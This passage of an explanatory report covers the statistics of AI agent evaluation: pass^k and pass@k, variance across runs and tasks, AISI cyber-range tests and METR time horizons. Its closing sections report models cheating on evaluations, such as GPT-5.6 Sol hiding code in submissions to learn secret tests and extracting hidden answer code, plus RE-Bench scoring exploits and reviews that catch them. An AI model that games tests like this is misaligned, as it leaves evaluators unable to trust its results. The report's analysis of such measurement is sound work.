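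A pass^k score also depends on which model plays the simulated user and judges the result. In 38 of the tasks, the agent has to question a simulated user, and Claude Opus 4.6 fills both roles. When GPT-5.4 replaced it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 dropped from 65.8% to 34.2% and GPT-5.4's dropped from 60.5% to 47.4%, which reversed their order.

### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty in an agent's average success rate. An agent's result on the same task varies from run to run, and the benchmark contains only some of the tasks that the agent might face in use. With M tasks and n runs of each, the variance of the average is

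[V + E / n] / M,

where V is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and E is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run. More runs reduce only the second term.

They illustrate this with a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The average success rate is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks would give a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the correct value. Even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would reduce it only to about 0.071. An evaluator can ignore V only if they don't need to predict performance on other tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks tested are a fair sample of those other tasks, and more runs can't correct a poor selection.

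Milletarì and Kundu also derive the exact variance of the pass^k estimate for a single task:

Σ [C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), for r from 1 to k.

The expression in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k runs have exactly r runs in common. If an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time, its true pass^3 on that task is 0.73. The standard error of the estimate is 0.44 with three runs and 0.16 with 20, so three runs give a very imprecise estimate for a single task.

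In practice, p is unknown, so the evaluator uses c/n instead. If every run succeeds, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the agent may still fail on later runs. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and eight in eight with a rate as low as 69%.

The same analysis casts doubt on the ranking in *Claw-Eval*. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 on general tasks, 70.8% to 68.3%, amounts to four tasks out of 161. Each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points if the tasks are an independent sample, though a direct comparison on the same tasks could be more precise. The tasks aren't entirely independent, because the full suite of 300 has only 245 distinct scenarios, some of them in both Chinese and English. Ye and colleagues report that average scores varied little between runs, typically by 1.2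 points, but that figure doesn't account for the choice of tasks or the larger uncertainty in pass^3.

### What pass@k doesn't predict about training

If an agent can solve a task occasionally, training might teach it to solve the task every time. Milletarì and Kundu accept that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be a reason to train a model, but the gap does not measure the room for improvement, because they warn that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" the performance that training can achieve.

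Training may teach an agent to solve tasks it never solved before, so its pass@k before training isn't an upper limit on its success rate afterward. Training may also fail to make occasional successes more frequent. If an agent has even a tiny chance of solving each task, its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, so pass@k at large k can't forecast the agent's success rate after training.

On the 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the average success rate of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters rose from about 52% to 61% after reinforcement learning. Pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, also rose. Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, didn't change significantly, and pass@20 was almost the same. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, while adding few new ones.

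Although the averages rose, the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks while rising on 291. Some of these changes are due to chance, but a company that depends on a task where performance got worse wouldn't benefit from the higher average.

### Objections to pass^k

Unless an agent is perfect on a task, its pass^k on that task approaches zero as k grows. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a pass^8 of 92%, a pass^100 of 37% and a pass^1000 of almost zero. An evaluator can therefore make a good agent look bad by choosing a large k. As with best submission@k, scores with different values of k aren't comparable. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task has a pass^3 of 73% and a pass^8 of 43%.

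Pass^k falls as k grows, which is also the reason to use it, because small failure rates matter when an agent repeats a job. Evaluators can avoid choosing an arbitrary k by publishing the number of successes on each task. Anyone can then estimate pass^k for any k up to n, the number of runs per task. El Filali and Bedar call pass^k "the true measure of production readiness" for agents that work without supervision. That is too strong, since readiness also depends on what happens when the agent fails.

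Pass^k counts all failures equally. In one *Claw-Eval* task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero in all three runs because they emailed one of them without asking. An agent that asked first but left out too many details would also fail, although the user could easily correct that. Ye and colleagues give every safety violation a zero because, they argue, an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action isn't partly ready for use. They also record the type of each violation, so others can apply milder penalties without rerunning the agents.

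Some failures aren't the agent's fault. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o runs and traced four to errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. Occasional faults in the harness lower pass^k especially sharply. If the harness breaks in 5% of runs, even a perfect agent has a pass^8 of 66%. Graders can make agents look too reliable by missing failures. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a language model that judged runs from the transcript and the grading code missed 12 of 27 safety violations.

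The best reply to these objections is to report other measures alongside pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues' definition of reliability covers robustness, predictability and safety as well as consistency, and Milletarì and Kundu describe their statistics as a complement to such measures. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes adding the probability that an agent succeeds within a given number of steps. The method sorts the steps of recorded runs into states, such as planning or calling a tool, and estimates how often the agent moves from one state to another, or to success or failure. On simulated runs, its predictions were within about 0.05 of the observed success rates, but the paper leaves tests on real τ-bench runs to later work.

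Pass^k normally uses only the final result, so an agent that discards a good solution gets the same score as one that never found one. This matters little in τ-bench, where a change to a customer's order can be final and the agent has no earlier version to go back to. It matters more on open-ended tasks, where evaluators who have recorded the attempts can calculate pass^k once for the best attempts and once for the submissions. In the classifier example at the start, all four runs had an attempt that scored at least 0.70, but only two submissions did. Pass^2 at that threshold is therefore 1 for the best attempts and 1/6 for the submissions, and the whole difference comes from what the agent did after finding a good enough solution.

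## METR and UK AISI assessments: rare successes, success thresholds and runs that cheat

An agent that handles a request correctly in three runs out of ten is of little use to an airline, but one that breaks into a company's network that often is dangerous, because an attacker can try again after a failure. Evaluators who test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including AISI and METR, therefore care about the best an agent can do at least as much as about its reliability. The same model can look very different in their results depending on which of these a reader considers.

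### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

In AISI's test The Last Ones, an agent starts with access to a simulated corporate network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, such as exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

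The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed across its ten runs. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only the two models' averages would see a lead of six steps, but not that Mythos Preview could complete the attack and Claude Opus 4.6 never had.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from The Last Ones, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and treats each milestone an agent reaches as a submission. Progress counts as soon as the agent makes it, so a run's best attempt and its submission are the same. The gap between the best run and the average in these figures therefore comes entirely from between-run spread, not from within-run loss.

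A single success matters for risk because best-of-k scores assume conditions that an attacker meets. The attacker can pay for several runs and immediately tell which ones worked, because a successful run produces the stolen data. If the true success rate is 30%, nine independent runs have a 96% chance of producing at least one success.

This calculation assumes that the target doesn't react. The Last Ones has no active defenders and doesn't penalize an agent for setting off an alarm. In a real company, the first failed try might alert the security staff and make the next one harder. An attacker with many possible victims could avoid this by trying each company only once. The average success rate would then matter more than the chance of one success in k runs, because it determines how many companies the attacker breaches.

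### What a run of failures rules out

If an agent's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 30%, three runs would miss the ability about 34% of the time (0.7³).

The same formula gives an upper bound on p when no run succeeds. The bound is the success rate at which n failures in a row have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n.

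| Runs without a success | Chance of missing a 30% rate | Chance of missing a 10% rate | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 73% | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | almost 0 | less than 0.01% | 3.0% | 3% |

AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 five runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). None succeeded, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a success, or up to 30 billion tokens for one model on one test.

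Mythos Preview completed the attack three times, which shows that it can, but its success rate remains uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved after further training, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. That is twice the earlier version's 3 of 10, but these counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. If both versions were equally good and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, the later version would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time.

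A second network, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence. The earlier version could not complete it, and the later one did so in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, level with the first version of Mythos Preview, though ten runs allow only a rough comparison.

### A lower bound under particular conditions

Even a model's best result understates what it can do if the token budget is too small. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. For a collection of shorter cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness so that results stay comparable over time. AISI acknowledges that this setup underestimates models' abilities. With that limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. Without it, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth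 every time, so its failures on that task were due to the budget.

The results for a newer network, Zero Energy, show how quickly a low score can go out of date. AISI spent five months building it, without deliberately including a way for an attacker to get through. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run cost $168 and the fastest about $50, so an attacker could easily afford repeated runs.

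Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its "full attempts". Excluding runs that broke off early does not change the ceiling, but it could overstate the model's reliability if the agent caused the breakdown.

AISI describes the Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities. That is right for the models and network as tested, but not for the harder conditions an attacker would normally face. In the tests, the models ran without the public versions' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a technical error gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

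### Reading one curve at 50% and at 80%

METR's best-known measure doesn't use a maximum. Its time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given probability. The length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures difficulty and not how long the agent works. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR launches six runs of each task, marks each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

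chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is therefore 4^(1/β), which depends only on the slope. The table applies this formula to three Claude models. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is calculated from an adjusted value and the percentage change, which METR published together.

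| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Current until November 2026 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | About 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Current until November 2026 | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At least 5.2 |

A user who accepts a 50% chance of success could give Opus 4.5 tasks of nearly five hours, but one who needs 80% would have to stay under half an hour. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by only about 1.5. Because success falls off so slowly, requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon a lot. If the same curve held at 99%, the horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken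 ones could distort the result.

The slope doesn't show how consistent an agent is when it repeats one task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks each had a success rate of 50%, its pass@4 on the whole group would be about 65% and its pass^4 about 35%. The erratic agent from the earlier example, which scored 94% and 6% on these measures, could have the same 50% horizon.

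### How much the ratio can bear

Each of these horizons is quite uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and The Decoder reports that METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited data. The estimates also change with the tasks used. When METR introduced a larger suite in January 2026, the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11% and the one for GPT-5 by 55% (METR, 2026).

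The two horizons also come from one curve, so an error in its slope affects both. METR (2026) examined this in a March post on its modeling assumptions. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When an agent fails a few of them, the curve can fit those failures only with a shallower slope, which lowers the 80% horizon. The shallower slope also tends to raise the 50% horizon of the strongest models, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at that end.

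METR tested the effect of failures on short tasks by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few careless errors on trivial tasks can therefore make a model look less reliable at the 80% threshold and more capable at the 50% threshold.

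METR also fitted a curve with the same slope for all models, which predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than the other curves it compared. A common slope makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model, so the differences between the ratios in the table may be mostly noise. They are weak evidence that one model is more dependable than another relative to what it can do.

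A few tasks can affect a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve does. Without the public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of the drop to RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed every run of one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had failed on every run.

For Mythos Preview, we have only a lower bound on the 50% horizon, so the ratio is also a lower bound. Its 80% horizon was about 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6. With the same slope as Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would have been about 32 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite and twice the 16 hours above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. We can't tell from the data whether Mythos Preview was more reliable for its level of ability or better at everything. AISI had the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Without the cap on tokens, models succeeded so often that AISI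 couldn't calculate a horizon.

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

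Results were much poorer on work that a program can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

Reliability on everyday work may also be growing more slowly than the benchmark horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares those horizons with OpenAI's data on its own staff's tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of staff tasks that AI could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks that favor clear-cut tasks, which a program can mark as right or wrong.

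### Three horizons for one model

Every measure so far depends on what counts as a success. In METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), this definition mattered more than any choice of curve or threshold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. In one case, it hid code in intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

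| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a "robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. Each way of scoring cheating runs measures something different. Suppose an agent attempts a long task eight times. It succeeds twice and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats in the other three runs. Its success rate is 2/8 = 25% if the cheating runs count as failures, 2/5 = 40% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 5/8 = 63% if they count as successes.

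The 25% is the right figure for a user who needs honest work, since a cheating run doesn't deliver any. It may be too low as an estimate of the best the agent can do, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. The 63% is too high for both purposes, though the exploits are evidence of some skill at finding weaknesses in software.

Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well in them as in its honest runs. That is doubtful if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck. It also removes more data from some tasks than from others. METR had no honest runs from GPT-5.6 Sol for several long tasks, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that these tasks were some of the most informative. That is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

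METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, but it based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a smaller gap.

In an earlier case, the order of two models depended on how cheating runs were counted. gentic.news gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours if its cheating runs count as failures and about 13 hours if they count as successes. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, is well ahead of GPT-5.4 by the first count and slightly behind by the second.

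### Why cheating distorts a maximum most

Even rare cheating can dominate a best-of-k score if it goes undetected. Suppose an agent's honest runs at a task all score 0.5, and in 5% of runs it finds an exploit that scores 1.5. The mean rises only from 0.5 to 0.55. But the chance that at least one of 16 runs uses the exploit is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%, so the expected best of 16 more than doubles, to 1.06.

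The same happens with pass/fail scoring. If an agent can't solve a task honestly but passes by cheating in 5% of runs, its mean success rate is 5%, its pass@16 is 56% and its pass^16 is practically zero.

When the evaluator detects cheating and counts it as failure, the cheating mainly lowers measures of reliability. An agent that could solve a task honestly every time but cheats in 20% of runs has a pass@8 of nearly 100% and a pass^8 of 17%. The low figure is accurate for a user who wants honest work, but it reflects the agent's cheating rather than the difficulty of the task.

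RE-Bench's best-of-k scores are especially vulnerable to cheating because an exploit can push an open-ended score far above any honest result. In 2025, METR found that frontier models exploited the scoring of RE-Bench tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating during the model's evaluation.

A maximum at least takes less work to check than a mean. The evaluator can read the highest-scoring run, reject it if the agent cheated, and move on to the next until they find one without cheating. For a mean or a pass^k score, the evaluator has to review every successful run, and one of METR's evaluations has about 1,000 runs in total. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. If such a review catches 90% of the exploits in the example above, the chance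 that the best of 16 runs is an exploit falls from 56% to 8%.
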